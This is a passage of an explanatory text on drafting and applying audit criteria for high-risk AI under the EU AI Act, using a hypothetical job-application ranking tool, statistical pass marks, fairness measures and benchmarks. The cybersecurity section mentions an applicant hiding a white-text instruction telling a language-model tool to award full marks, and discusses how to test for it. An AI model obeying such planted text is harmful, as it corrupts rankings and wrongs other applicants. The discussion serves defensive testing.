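In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues carried out much of this procedure for the high-risk requirements as a whole. They work at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) and the Research Institutes of Sweden (RISE). All of their checks are public, unlike those in ForHumanity's AI Act catalogue.

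The researchers began by sorting the Act's duties into eleven groups. Seven follow the principles in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the Commission before the Act existed. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The researchers split the groups into 48 sub-requirements and based each one on an outside source that describes how to put it into practice. Most of these sources are international standards, the GDPR or an audit manual from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. Where these were not specific enough, the researchers used scientific papers.

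This produced 66 checks, each labelled as a control or a test and assigned to one or more targets: the data, the model, the processes or the final product. For example, Article 15 leads to the group on technical robustness, then to a sub-requirement on accuracy and uncertainty, and finally, through the ISACA manual, to a check on whether the model's confidence scores match its actual performance. This check is labelled as a test, and its target is the model.

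Counting the labels gives 53 controls and 13 tests.

| Requirement group | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
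| Risk management | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **53** | **13** |

Four out of five checks are therefore controls. 45 checks are aimed at least partly at processes and only nine at the model, so an auditor could do most of this work without seeing the system run. That is reasonable for quality management and record-keeping, where the duties are organisational, but it is a weakness for human oversight, which has no tests, and for data governance, where the only test is whether the data are encrypted.

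Even 13 is a generous count, because at least five of the tests check only whether someone else has carried out a particular exercise: stress tests, deliberate fault injection, simulated attacks, a review of the data for gaps in representation, and fairness metrics applied to protected groups. None of the five covers the results, so a hiring tool could do badly in every exercise and still satisfy the checks.

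The outside sources also influenced what the researchers thought to check. Seven of the nine data governance checks cite the GDPR, so they deal with matters such as consent, access rights and pseudonymisation. None of the nine covers errors in the training data, although Article 10 requires data to be as free of errors as possible. Starting from an established source saves work and makes a check easier to defend, but the drafter still has to review the Act for requirements the source does not cover.

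Several of the checks add obligations beyond the regulation, although Buscemi and colleagues say that their eleven groups add none. The human oversight group includes checks on whether users can give or withhold consent, set preferences and switch AI functions off for themselves. Other groups include checks for energy tracking, an independent ethics committee, the involvement of affected communities in design, and a secure portal for outside auditors. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems impose none of these on a provider. Most of the additions probably come from the older ethics guidelines, which were broader than the law. For the group on societal well-being, the researchers cite Articles 27 and 40, but Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights, and Article 40 is about standards.

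One wrong reference shows why the link back to the law matters. The mapping cites Article 18 for keeping automatic logs, but that article requires providers to keep documentation for ten years. Article 19 covers logs and requires providers to keep them for at least six months. An auditor who followed the mapping could fault a provider for deleting logs it was entitled to delete.

These are faults in a first version, and Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a reference for others to extend. They have tried it on one system, at the vehicle manufacturer Scania. The gap for Article 14 is still serious, because none of the seven human oversight checks mentions automation bias or tests whether the person in charge understands the system's limits.

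### A bad first draft for a hiring tool

In this hypothetical example, a provider sells a tool that ranks applications for office jobs. The tool scores each application from 0 to 100 on how well it matches the job description and lists the applications by score. Next to each score, it shows the three factors that affected the score most. A recruiter at the employer reads the list and decides whom to invite. The tool sends nothing to applicants.

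Annex III covers systems used "to analyse and/or filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", so the tool is high-risk. ForHumanity would class it as a résumé scoring algorithm.

A recruiter with one free afternoon and 200 applications ranked by an AI tool may well read only the top 20. The tool has then in effect rejected the other 180 people, even though a human made every formal decision. Article 14(4)(b) addresses part of this problem by requiring the provider to deliver the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Product laws rarely name a psychological bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications.

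A hurried drafter might turn Article 14 into this criterion:

> The provider shall ensure that recruiters are adequately trained, remain aware of automation bias and can effectively override the tool where appropriate, and that applicants can opt out of automated ranking. Evidence: human oversight policy.

This sounds responsible, but it contains all five of the faults that are most common in audit criteria.

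The criterion makes several claims at once, so an auditor who finds that recruiters can override the tool but have had no training cannot record both findings with a single yes or no. Experienced drafters make the same mistake. Under the GDPR, a national authority must obtain an opinion from the European Data Protection Board before approving certification criteria. One such opinion, EDPB (2025), dealt with a German scheme. According to PPC Land's *European board requires 26 changes to German data privacy certification*, the scheme covered processing in a "fair and transparent manner" but never assessed fairness separately. The board also objected to criteria that described how consent works instead of requiring it, a problem that consistently using "shall" would prevent.

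A criterion can fail by accepting a document as evidence without checking whether the document has any effect. A provider can write an excellent oversight policy for a tool whose rankings nobody ever questions. The drafter can spot this fault by asking whether a company that ignored its own document would still pass. AESIA's guide proposes a good test for automation bias, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether people notice. But for this mode, the guide's documentation list includes only the manuals that describe it, not the results of using it. ForHumanity's 2023 audit manual places automation bias in an "Awareness Curriculum", for which the obvious evidence is an attendance sheet, and that wouldn't show whether the training worked.

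The wording is circular because "adequately", "effectively" and "appropriate" are as vague as the law they are meant to clarify. A quick check is to cross out such words, which here leaves "trained" and "can override the tool", with no indication of how much training or what kind of override would be enough. Langer and colleagues give a similar sample item, whether the overseer "has received adequate training", but they present it as a direct translation of Article 14 that still needs refining. One of the LIST and RISE checks is whether operators can intervene "when necessary", which gives an auditor no more guidance than the Act does.

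The draft has no criteria for the tool's limits, the interpretation of scores or the means of stopping the tool. Omissions like these are the hardest fault to see because nothing in the draft points to them, so the drafter has to go through the Act phrase by phrase and look for words that no criterion covers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) suggests where to look first. Of the tools it examined, which help companies work out their duties, nine covered the transparency rules of Article 50, but only four covered logging under Article 12 and only four covered accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15. The Article 15 duties are among the hardest to quantify, so drafters may be leaving out what is difficult to check rather than what matters least.

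The same comparison in the other direction shows that the opt-out for applicants is an invented duty, because nothing in Article 14 supports it. The GDPR restricts some fully automated decisions, but that is a separate law. A scheme owner may still include an opt-out if it believes applicants deserve one, as long as it labels the criterion as its own. The demand that the provider "ensure" training is a milder case, since it requires control over another company's staff that the provider does not have.

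### The repaired criteria

The repaired version has six criteria, all addressed to the provider and all tests of the final product.

| No. | Criterion | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider shall supply instructions from which recruiters can tell which applications the tool is not built to rank. | Each participant's answers in a trial with sample applications, some of them unsuitable | Article 14(4)(a), understanding |
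| 2 | The provider shall build the tool to warn the recruiter on screen when a fault listed in the risk file occurs. | Screen recordings and logs from a session in which the auditor triggers a sample of the faults | Article 14(4)(a), monitoring |
| 3 | The provider shall deliver the tool in a form that lets recruiters notice and correct wrong rankings. | Results of a trial with planted errors, and the list of errors, fixed beforehand | Article 14(4)(b), read with 14(1) |
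| 4 | The provider shall present scores so that recruiters draw correct conclusions from them. | Answers to set questions about sample results, with an answer key fixed beforehand | Article 14(4)(c) |
| 5 | The provider shall build the tool so that a recruiter's decision replaces the ranking in every later step. | A trace of ten applicants whom the auditor moves up or down, through every shortlist, report and export | Article 14(4)(d) |
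| 6 | The provider shall build the tool so that a recruiter can switch off the ranking and keep working with the full list. | A screen recording, with the number of applications before and after | Article 14(4)(e) |

The score measures only how well an application matches the job description. A question for criterion 4 might be whether a score of 80 means the applicant has an 80 per cent chance of doing the job well. The correct answer is no, and a recruiter who thinks it is yes will trust the ranking too much.

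Criterion 5 can cover disregarding, overriding and reversing together because the recruiter does all three in this tool by changing the list. If the tool sent rejections automatically, reversing one would need a separate criterion. The scheme should state that Article 14(5), which requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, does not apply. Otherwise, a reader may think the drafter forgot it. Article 14(3) requires the oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, and this is best checked with the risk file under Article 9.

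The trial for criterion 3 could adapt AESIA's forced-error mode, which should run in a test environment so that it cannot affect real people. Suppose that 12 recruiters use the tool to work through several batches of applications in which the provider has planted ten wrong rankings, for instance by putting an applicant who lacks a required licence near the top. The recruiters then look for unsuitable applicants in comparable batches without the tool, so that the auditor can tell automation bias from ordinary carelessness. If they catch eight out of ten on their own but only four out of ten with the tool, the difference is a fair measure of how far they over-rely on it.

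The word "remain" in the Act suggests that awareness has to last, so the provider should repeat the trial after the recruiters have used the tool for perhaps two weeks. The results will still tend to make the tool look better than it is, because people who know they are in a trial usually pay more attention than they would on an ordinary working day.

Article 14(1) supports this criterion because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and recruiters who know about automation bias and still approve most of the wrong rankings are not doing so. The JRC also expects the official standards to say how providers should test whether oversight measures work, with human participants where needed. A provider could still object, with some force, that the criterion invents a duty, because the Act asks only that recruiters can be aware of the bias, not that they overcome it. The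 draft standard has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, and a cautious scheme owner could copy this division by adding a seventh criterion that covers awareness alone. The draft's public comment period ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN, so the final text may differ.

The record for criterion 3 should make this reasoning visible:

- **Legal text:** Article 14(4)(b), read with Article 14(1), as in force after July 2026
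- **Bearer:** the provider, under Article 16(a)
- **Open term:** "remain aware" means that recruiters still correct wrong rankings two weeks after they start using the tool
- **Type and target:** test, final product
- **Evidence:** list of planted errors, results for each participant with and without the tool, version number
- **Status:** interpretation, because the Act mentions awareness and the criterion measures behaviour

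The provider can then see which step to dispute, and a market surveillance authority can accept the other five criteria even if it rejects this one. The record still lacks a pass mark, and setting one requires separate statistical reasoning.

Cost is the main argument against criteria like these. Langer and colleagues note that tests with people take time and expertise, that results from one setting may not hold in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding tests where its answers are unclear. In this example, an auditor could probably check criteria 2, 5 and 6 in a day, and one trial with the same recruiters could provide evidence for criteria 1, 3 and 4. The expense would be modest for a provider with hundreds of customers but heavy for a start-up with three, which could reasonably use fewer participants and accept a less certain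 result. The start-up could also save money on later versions by retesting only the criteria affected by a change. For example, a new way of displaying scores would require a new trial for criteria 3 and 4, but not for criterion 1, which tests the instructions.

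## Setting pass marks and test sizes

A criterion that relies on a test needs a number to separate a pass from a failure, and the AI Act lets the provider set that number. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the amended provision, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act does not explain "probabilistic", but the word suggests a threshold that, unlike a bare percentage, allows for chance.

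A claim such as "the tool is 86 per cent accurate" depends on what the provider counts as correct, which cases it tests and how many. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that these choices are partly moral because they determine which mistakes people will have to live with. They also note that "accuracy" in Article 15 is broader than the statistic of that name. In its request for standards, the Commission uses the word to mean a system's capability to perform its task, so a provider can measure it in several ways.

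### What to count

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with a skin cancer app that has a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent in detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could be about as accurate across the whole population.

The tool that ranks job applicants has the same problem. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 applications, and a panel of experienced recruiters decides that 200 of the applicants are suitable. The auditor counts a result as correct if the tool gives a suitable applicant at least 50 points or an unsuitable one fewer than 50. A tool that gave everyone zero would then be 80 per cent accurate. Two more useful tools could also have the same accuracy and behave very differently:

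| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants with 50 points or more | 160 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Unsuitable applicants with 50 points or more | 100 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Accuracy (share of all results that are correct) | 86% | 86% |
| Recall (share of suitable applicants the tool finds) | 80% | 40% |
| Precision (share of high scorers who are suitable) | 62% | 80% |

Tool B misses 120 suitable people, though a busy recruiter might prefer it because its high scores are more reliable. Article 9 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not recruiters' time, so a criterion for this tool should set a pass mark for recall as well as accuracy.

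The provider could instead combine the two kinds of error in one score. If overlooking a suitable applicant counts five times as much as promoting an unsuitable one, Tool A gets 300 penalty points and Tool B gets 620. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that such a factor assumes the two harms can be weighed against each other. For melanoma, that would mean weighing a patient's death against the health service's efficiency. The popular F-score, which combines precision and recall, is even harder for an outsider to interpret because its weighting is not linear. Separate figures for the two kinds of error are better for an audit, though the provider still has to decide how strict to be about each.

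### Which cases to test

As in TÜV AUSTRIA's performance test, the auditor needs fresh cases that resemble real use. Stratified sampling helps by fixing each relevant group's share of the sample, but it becomes difficult when several characteristics matter at once. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that developers often get the shares right for each characteristic but not for combinations of them, so a sample can contain enough women and enough black people but hardly any black women.

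Related cases can also make test results misleading. In melanoma research, several images may come from one patient, and splitting the data by patient gives a better idea of how a model will perform on new patients. Applications for the same vacancy are similarly related, because a tool that misinterprets the job description may assess many of the applicants wrongly.

The provider should not test many versions on small samples and report only the best result. If ten versions were each right 84 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, the best score in tests of 1,000 cases would average almost 86 per cent. Testing the final version on a fresh sample, preferably one the auditor has drawn, prevents this overstatement.

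Checking compliance with Article 10 requires numbers for the training data too. An auditor can recheck a random sample of records, and if 12 out of 400 have the wrong label, the estimated error rate is 3 per cent. To check representativeness, the provider can compare each group's share of the data with its share of the expected applicants. For a small group, the tool's results are better evidence than a matching share, because the group can have its correct share and still supply too few examples for the model to learn from.

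### How sure the result is

A test on 1,000 applications is only a sample, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different result. The usual approximate formula for the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct results, n is the number of cases, and 1.96 is the value for 95 per cent confidence. If an auditor repeated the whole test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals from p minus the margin to p plus the margin would contain the tool's true accuracy.

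With 860 correct results out of 1,000, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 83.8 to 88.2 per cent. If the pass mark is 85 per cent, the estimate is above it but the lower end of the interval is below it, so whether the system passes depends on how the scheme's rules treat uncertainty.

| Rule | Verdict on 860 out of 1,000 | Effect |
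|---|---|---|
| The estimate must reach 85% | Pass | A tool slightly below the mark can pass by luck |
| The lower end must reach 85% | Fail | The provider must show that the tool is good enough |
| The upper end must reach 85% | Pass | A smaller test makes it easier to pass |

The upper-end rule is bad because a provider could pass a poor tool by testing it on very few cases. The choice between the other two is harder. Under the estimate rule, a tool that is really right 84 per cent of the time would pass about one test in five. That tool would almost never pass under the lower-end rule, which requires 871 correct results out of 1,000. But under the same rule, a tool that is really right 86 per cent of the time, which is good enough, would pass only about one test in six.

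The provider can reduce that risk with a larger test. Solving the formula for the number of cases gives:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

For a margin of one point at 86 per cent accuracy, this comes to about 4,600 cases. A result of exactly 86 per cent would then just pass under the lower-end rule. But a tool with a true accuracy of 86 per cent will score below 86 per cent in about half of all tests, so a provider that wants a four-in-five chance of passing needs roughly 9,500 cases.

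The lower-end rule is still the better one for certification, because it gives the provider a reason to test more. Providers may object that it amounts to a hidden increase in the pass mark, especially for small firms that cannot pay recruiters to judge thousands of applications. The scheme owner can partly answer this objection by publishing the rule in advance and setting the pass mark at the level people need, with no added safety margin.

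The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 1,000 applications come from 20 vacancies with 50 applicants each, and results for the same vacancy have a slight correlation of 0.05. The sample is then equivalent to only about 290 independent cases, and the margin grows from 2.2 to 4 points. The auditor can account for this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing data and measuring how much the result varies. Here the auditor should redraw whole vacancies instead of single applications. The formula also fails near 100 per cent. For 20 correct results out of 20, it gives a margin of zero, although an exact calculation puts the lower end of the range at 83 per cent.

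Some AI systems also give different answers to the same input. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) suggest measuring such a system first under fixed settings and then under small, controlled changes that resemble normal operation. Test laboratories would report how much the results vary between runs and between hardware set-ups.

### Results for groups of people

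Annex IV requires the technical file to state how accurate the system is for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 applicants are over 60, and the tool gets 64 of them right, or 80 per cent. The margin is about 9 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 71 to 89 per cent. For the other 920 applicants, the tool is right 86.5 per cent of the time. The margin on the 6.5-point gap between the two groups is also about 9 points, so the test cannot show that the tool is worse for older applicants, or rule out a gap of 15 points.

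The criterion should set a maximum margin of error for each group and treat a wider one as missing evidence. Passing the tool because the test found "no significant difference" would be a common mistake. For a margin of three points at 80 per cent accuracy, the provider needs about 680 applicants over 60. A random sample would need about 8,500 applications to include that many. The provider can test fewer by adding extra older applicants and correcting for their larger share when calculating the overall figure.

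Checking many groups creates the opposite problem, because with ten separate 95 per cent intervals there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one misses the true value. A scheme can use the risk file to name the groups in advance, and require a second sample when one fails.

The provider also has to know who belongs to which group. Age and sex are fairly easy to record, but data on ethnicity or disability have special protection under the GDPR. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias is now wider. Providers therefore have one less reason not to test, though applicants may still refuse to give the information.

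### When fairness measures disagree

Equal accuracy is just one possible meaning of fairness. The table below shows Tool A's results for men and women separately. A high score is 50 points or more.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Suitable applicants | 150 | 50 |
| Suitable applicants with a high score | 120 | 40 |
| Unsuitable applicants with a high score | 56 | 44 |
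| Share of all applicants with a high score | 29.3% | 21.0% |
| Share of suitable applicants with a high score | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 86.5% |

One reasonable measure compares how often each group gets a high score. The rate for women is 72 per cent of the rate for men, so the tool fails if the threshold is 80 per cent, one of ForHumanity's examples. Another reasonable measure compares the chance of a high score for suitable men and suitable women. The tool passes on this measure because the chances are the same.

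Both calculations are correct. The panel judged a quarter of the men suitable but only an eighth of the women. Any tool that makes errors at the same rates for both groups will therefore give high scores to a larger share of the men. To bring the selection rates together, the provider would have to accept a tool that gives low scores to more of the suitable men or high scores to more of the unsuitable women.

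The better measure depends largely on how trustworthy the panel is. If the recruiters marked women down for career breaks, equal recall shows only that the tool has copied their prejudice, whereas selection rates do not depend on the panel. But if the job requires a licence that fewer women in the sample hold, an auditor using selection rates would attribute to the tool a difference it did not cause.

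A sensible criterion would use both measures. Equal recall would be the pass mark, and a low ratio of selection rates would oblige the provider to investigate the cause, including the panel's judgements. The provider must set the pass mark before the test, because otherwise it could report whichever measure the tool passes. The test also needs more data than this example contains, since a recall of 80 per cent among only 50 suitable women has a margin of error of plus or minus 11 percentage points.

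### Robustness and cybersecurity

To test robustness, the auditor can run the same applications twice, the second time with spelling mistakes or an unusual layout. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applications, 30 correct results become wrong and 10 wrong ones become correct. Accuracy falls by 2 points, with a margin of about 1.2 points. Using two separate samples of 1,000 would leave a margin of about 3.1 points, so reusing the same applications saves a lot of work. The pass mark can be a maximum loss of accuracy for each type of disturbance.

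Averages are less useful for cybersecurity, because an attacker who finds one method that works will use it again. If the tool runs on a language model, an applicant might hide an instruction in white text telling it to award full marks. If an auditor makes 300 independent attempts at random from a defined set of attacks and none succeeds, the success rate for that set is probably below 1 per cent, but this gives no assurance about attacks outside the set. A better pass mark is that no attack succeeds in testing that covers a stated list of attacks and lasts a stated number of working hours, and that the provider repairs and retests any weakness found.

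### Who should set the pass mark

With the choices for the hiring tool filled in, an accuracy criterion might read:

> On a fresh random sample of applications from at least 200 vacancies, the tool shall give correct results for at least 85 per cent of applicants and high scores to at least 75 per cent of suitable applicants. For each rate, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval shall be no lower than the required figure.

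Somebody still has to decide that 85 and 75 are the right numbers. There are four candidates.

| Who sets the mark | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Knows the system and its intended use | Can choose a figure the system already reaches |
| Scheme owner | Can hold competing products to the same mark | Has no public mandate and may go easy on clients |
| General standard | Can carry legal weight across the EU | Cannot fit one figure to every use |
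| Sector profile | Can reflect the harm in a particular use | Needs agreement within the sector |

At present the provider sets the pass mark, and some private criteria hardly restrict its choice. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a list of actions for showing compliance, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits have been documented. A hiring tool that was right 55 per cent of the time could pass that item if the provider had documented them. The JRC expects the official standards to restrict the provider's choice more.

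Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards specify the process and the evidence, such as how to plan a test, report uncertainty and document the data. Sector profiles would then add the metrics, operating conditions and thresholds for a particular use. They reason that AI is usually one component of a larger system, and that the harm from an error depends on the people and procedures around it. Content moderation can tolerate a rate of missed cases that would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A general standard might therefore define a family of robustness tests. A clinical profile would set the minimum share of sick patients that a triage system must detect, and a rail profile would use the same tests with different limits. Laboratories could use the same tools and skills across sectors.

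The case against general thresholds is convincing, but the case for sector profiles is weaker. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even specialised standards will settle the hard choices, because European standard-setters usually avoid moral questions and experts do not agree on acceptable error rates. They mention two specialised technical reports in preparation, on computer vision and natural language. These are divided by technology rather than by sector, so the language report could cover both a hiring tool and a translation program.

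A sector may also be too broad a category. In the melanoma example, a system that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supports general practitioners could be less accurate, even though both are used in the same hospital for the same disease. Bisconti and Galisai could reply that a profile can be as narrow as necessary, but then someone has to write and update a great many of them. Their best examples, medicine and transport, also have much more experience than recruitment in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

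When nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing the system in stages, with safeguards and close monitoring. This is useful after the system is sold, but the provider still needs a pass mark before then.

For hiring tools, it would probably work best if the scheme owner fixed everything except the pass mark. It can prescribe the metrics, the sampling method, the uncertainty rule and the groups, and require a comparison with recruiters who assess the same applications without the tool. The provider would have to justify any pass mark below the recruiters' result. This leaves open whether to compare the tool with an average recruiter or a very good one. A reason to demand better than average performance is that a popular tool repeats its mistakes at hundreds of employers, while one recruiter's blind spot affects only one.

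### What benchmark suites can contribute

Providers that build on a large language model can also use ready-made tests. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, describe a suite from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. They collected requirements from the whole Act, translated them into properties already studied in language models, and chose existing benchmarks for each property. For robustness, the suite measures how much spelling errors, dialect or paraphrasing worsen a model's answers to knowledge questions. For fairness, one benchmark tests whether people's sex affects the model's judgement of their income.

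This method can cover only what researchers have learned to measure. The suite has no benchmark for human oversight, because Guldimann and colleagues regard it as a matter for the whole system, and none for explainability, because they found no adequate tool. For interpretability, they measure whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, which is useful but much narrower than what Article 13 requires. Their checks on training data look for toxic language and for hostile wording around the names of groups, but they could not run these checks for the 12 models they tested because they had no access to the data.

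Every benchmark produces a score from 0 to 1, and the suite averages the scores at each level. Guldimann and colleagues justify the simple average by noting that the Act does not rank its requirements. But a provider must meet every requirement that applies to it, and an average lets a good result on one offset a bad result on another. Qwen1.5-72B, for example, scored 0.84 for absence of bias and 0.37 for absence of discrimination, which averaged to 0.60. All 12 models received a perfect score for protecting privacy, but only because the benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them.

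Scores also go out of date. According to the software page for *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, the developers are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy or whose questions may have leaked into training data. They have also changed how they run some of the others, and they warn against comparing scores from the old and new versions. A criterion that required only "0.8 on COMPL-AI" would therefore have no fixed meaning.

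Guldimann and colleagues say that they cannot yet turn scores into findings about compliance, and that COMPL-AI is not official audit software. INSAIT was less careful when it publicised results for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describing their low toxicity as "an important aspect of their compliance with the EU AI Act". *Eclipse PanEval*, a newer suite that the Eclipse Foundation is building on Chinese evaluation software, is also for general-purpose models, so its scores will need the same caution.

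COMPL-AI tests a model in isolation, whereas the high-risk requirements apply to a system with an intended purpose. A hiring tool adds instructions, scoring rules, filters and a screen design to the model, and a recruiter acts on the result. To rely on a benchmark score, an auditor would have to show that the tool uses the same model version and settings, that the benchmark task resembles ranking applicants, and that the rest of the tool does not change the outcome. The competition mathematics and programming problems in the current suite do not resemble ranking applicants.

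A poor benchmark score is more informative than a good one. If a model handles spelling errors badly, the auditor has a strong reason to test the hiring tool on misspelled applications, but the tool can still handle them badly even if the model scores well. Benchmarks also help a provider choose between models and quickly notice when a supplier's update has changed something. In the audit itself, COMPL-AI is most useful as a source of methods. For example, the auditor can apply its spelling and paraphrasing changes to real job applications and measure the loss of accuracy.

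## Carrying out the audit

Once a scheme has criteria and pass marks, an auditor can apply them to a real product. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* covers the procedure from the contract to the possible withdrawal of a certificate. ForHumanity has redefined some kinds of evidence since the 2023 edition, but the main steps still appear to apply.

The example is again the tool that ranks applicants for office jobs. Suppose its provider runs the software on its own servers for 40 employers and wants a certificate for version 4.2.

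### Agreeing on what to audit

Under the manual, the company chooses the target of evaluation and writes it into its contract with the certification body. The company must identify the AI component and its purpose, list the personal data involved, and state where the processing begins and ends. It also draws a diagram of the data flows and must justify excluding from the target any connected system shown in it.

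Each scheme has its own list of what the contract must specify. The manual's example comes from data protection law and has no entry for a version number, which the auditor records only at the end, in the report. That is too late for software that changes every month. A contract for an AI Act audit should name the version at the outset, along with any settings that customers can change. For the ranking tool, the description might read:

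> The target of the audit is version 4.2 of the ranking tool with its default settings, as hosted for employers in the EU and used to rank applications for office jobs. It includes the scoring model, the recruiter's screen, shortlists, weekly reports and the export to the employer's personnel software, but not the personnel software itself.

The auditor should not let the provider leave out the export, even if the provider argues that it is a routine file transfer. ForHumanity does not allow a target that could mislead the public, and employers would expect a certificate for a ranking tool to cover the rankings that end up in their records. The description of the tool's use also matters, because the auditor selects the employment criteria by matching the tool to a category in ForHumanity's *AEDT Certification Use Case Definitions* (2026).

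Components from other companies are harder to audit. ForHumanity's scheme for the UK version of the GDPR requires a separate certificate for any AI component that an outside data processor supplies. A similar rule under the AI Act would be a serious obstacle for a small provider that builds on a large company's language model, because the provider could hardly make that company undergo an audit.

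### The plan and the opening meeting

The certification body next writes a certification plan, which records the target, the laws that apply and the company's role under them. It also lists the documents the auditor expects, the dates of any tests, and the access the auditor needs to buildings or networks, including permission for intrusive security scans. If the auditor expects to depart from an evaluation method named in the criteria, the plan must include this too.

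At the opening meeting, the certification body and the provider check the scope of the audit and the names and roles of everyone taking part. The certification body also confirms that it is impartial and has the authority to award the certificate. This would be a good time to ask whether the provider already holds a certificate under CORE, the general scheme that ForHumanity treats as a prerequisite.

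Auditors save time by announcing which documents they expect, but a company with poor records then learns what to write before the auditor arrives. The plan should therefore name types of records, such as the log of recruiters' changes to the ranking, without revealing which employers or applicants the auditor will look at.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Each of ForHumanity's six kinds of evidence has a typical weakness.

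| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | That a supplier promised to announce changes to its model | That the supplier kept the promise |
| Correspondence | That a manager knew about a fault on a certain date | That nobody knew earlier, since the company may not have produced every email |
| Internal log, register or database | That a recruiter moved an applicant at 10:14 and what the tool did next | Anything the software did not record, or recorded wrongly |
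| Internal procedure manual | What staff are supposed to do | What they do on a busy day |
| Public disclosure | What the provider told its customers about accuracy | That the figure is right |
| Physical testing | How this version behaved under the test conditions | How it behaves in other conditions or after an update |

Under the 2023 manual, "physical testing" can mean examining records of past events, watching a current event or running a technical test. To check whether a company can restore its data from a backup, for example, an auditor may ask staff to do it while she watches. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*, which contains the newer definitions, replaces records of past events with interviews. This is only partly an improvement, because interviews can reveal that nobody uses the official procedure but can also produce well-rehearsed answers. The new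 wording also refers to "documentation of" interviews, inspections and tests, so a certification body could apparently accept the provider's own test report without examining the product itself.

The 2026 definition of a procedure manual is weaker than the earlier one. It drops the word "operational" and the rule against relying on high-level policies, and it adds notifications, studies and meeting minutes to the documents that count. The 2026 definitions are for a guide to buying AI, so an auditor of a provider should probably keep to the earlier, stricter ones until ForHumanity revises its manual.

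An auditor can usefully combine the six kinds by following one decision from beginning to end. ForHumanity expects a company to document the arguments on each side of a decision, the conclusion, the risk it accepted and the action that followed. Identifying a risk and a remedy is not enough if nobody applies the remedy. Suppose an employer complained that the tool ranked applicants with foreign diplomas too low. The auditor can look for the complaint in the correspondence, the discussion in the minutes, the repair in the change log and the effect in a new test. A company would find it much harder to invent four records that agree with each other than to write a convincing policy.

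### What a notified body can demand

For biometric systems, the law gives a notified body much of the access that other auditors must negotiate. According to SpringLex's *Annex VII Conformity based on an assessment of the quality management system*, an online copy of the provision, the provider must submit separate applications for its quality management system and its technical documentation. It must also declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This makes it harder for a provider to approach several assessors and choose the most lenient, as a company seeking a private certificate can easily do.

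If the documentation is not enough, the notified body can look at the data, require more evidence or tests, and carry out its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It may examine the model only after all other reasonable means of checking conformity have proved insufficient.

| Power | Notified body under Annex VII | Private auditor |
|---|---|---|
| See the quality management records and technical file | The provider must submit them | Only if the contract grants it |
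| Use the training, validation and test data | Full access where relevant and necessary, if appropriate by remote connection | Only if the contract grants it |
| Require further evidence or tests | Yes | Only if the contract grants it |
| Run its own tests | Yes, and it must do so where the provider's tests do not satisfy it | As an ordinary customer could, or further if the contract grants it |
| Examine the model and its parameters | On a reasoned request, after other means have failed | Only if the contract grants it |
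| Return for periodic audits | Yes, to check the quality management system | Only if the contract grants it |
| Refuse a certificate | Yes, with detailed reasons | Yes |

A private auditor's main leverage is the right to refuse the certificate. This works well on a provider that badly needs the certificate to win a customer, but a provider that can choose a different auditor has less reason to cooperate. The contract should therefore settle the auditor's access before work starts, including the right to choose samples and repeat the provider's tests.

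A private contract can also give the auditor more access than Annex VII does. It could let the auditor examine the model on the first day, without having to exhaust other methods. This would help if an unexplained gap between men and women made the auditor suspect that the model infers an applicant's sex from hobbies. But a provider can grant access only to what it has. If the tool sends applications to another company's language model over the internet, the provider cannot hand over that model's parameters, and its agreement with the supplier under Article 25(4) determines what the auditor can learn.

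### Auditing two criteria

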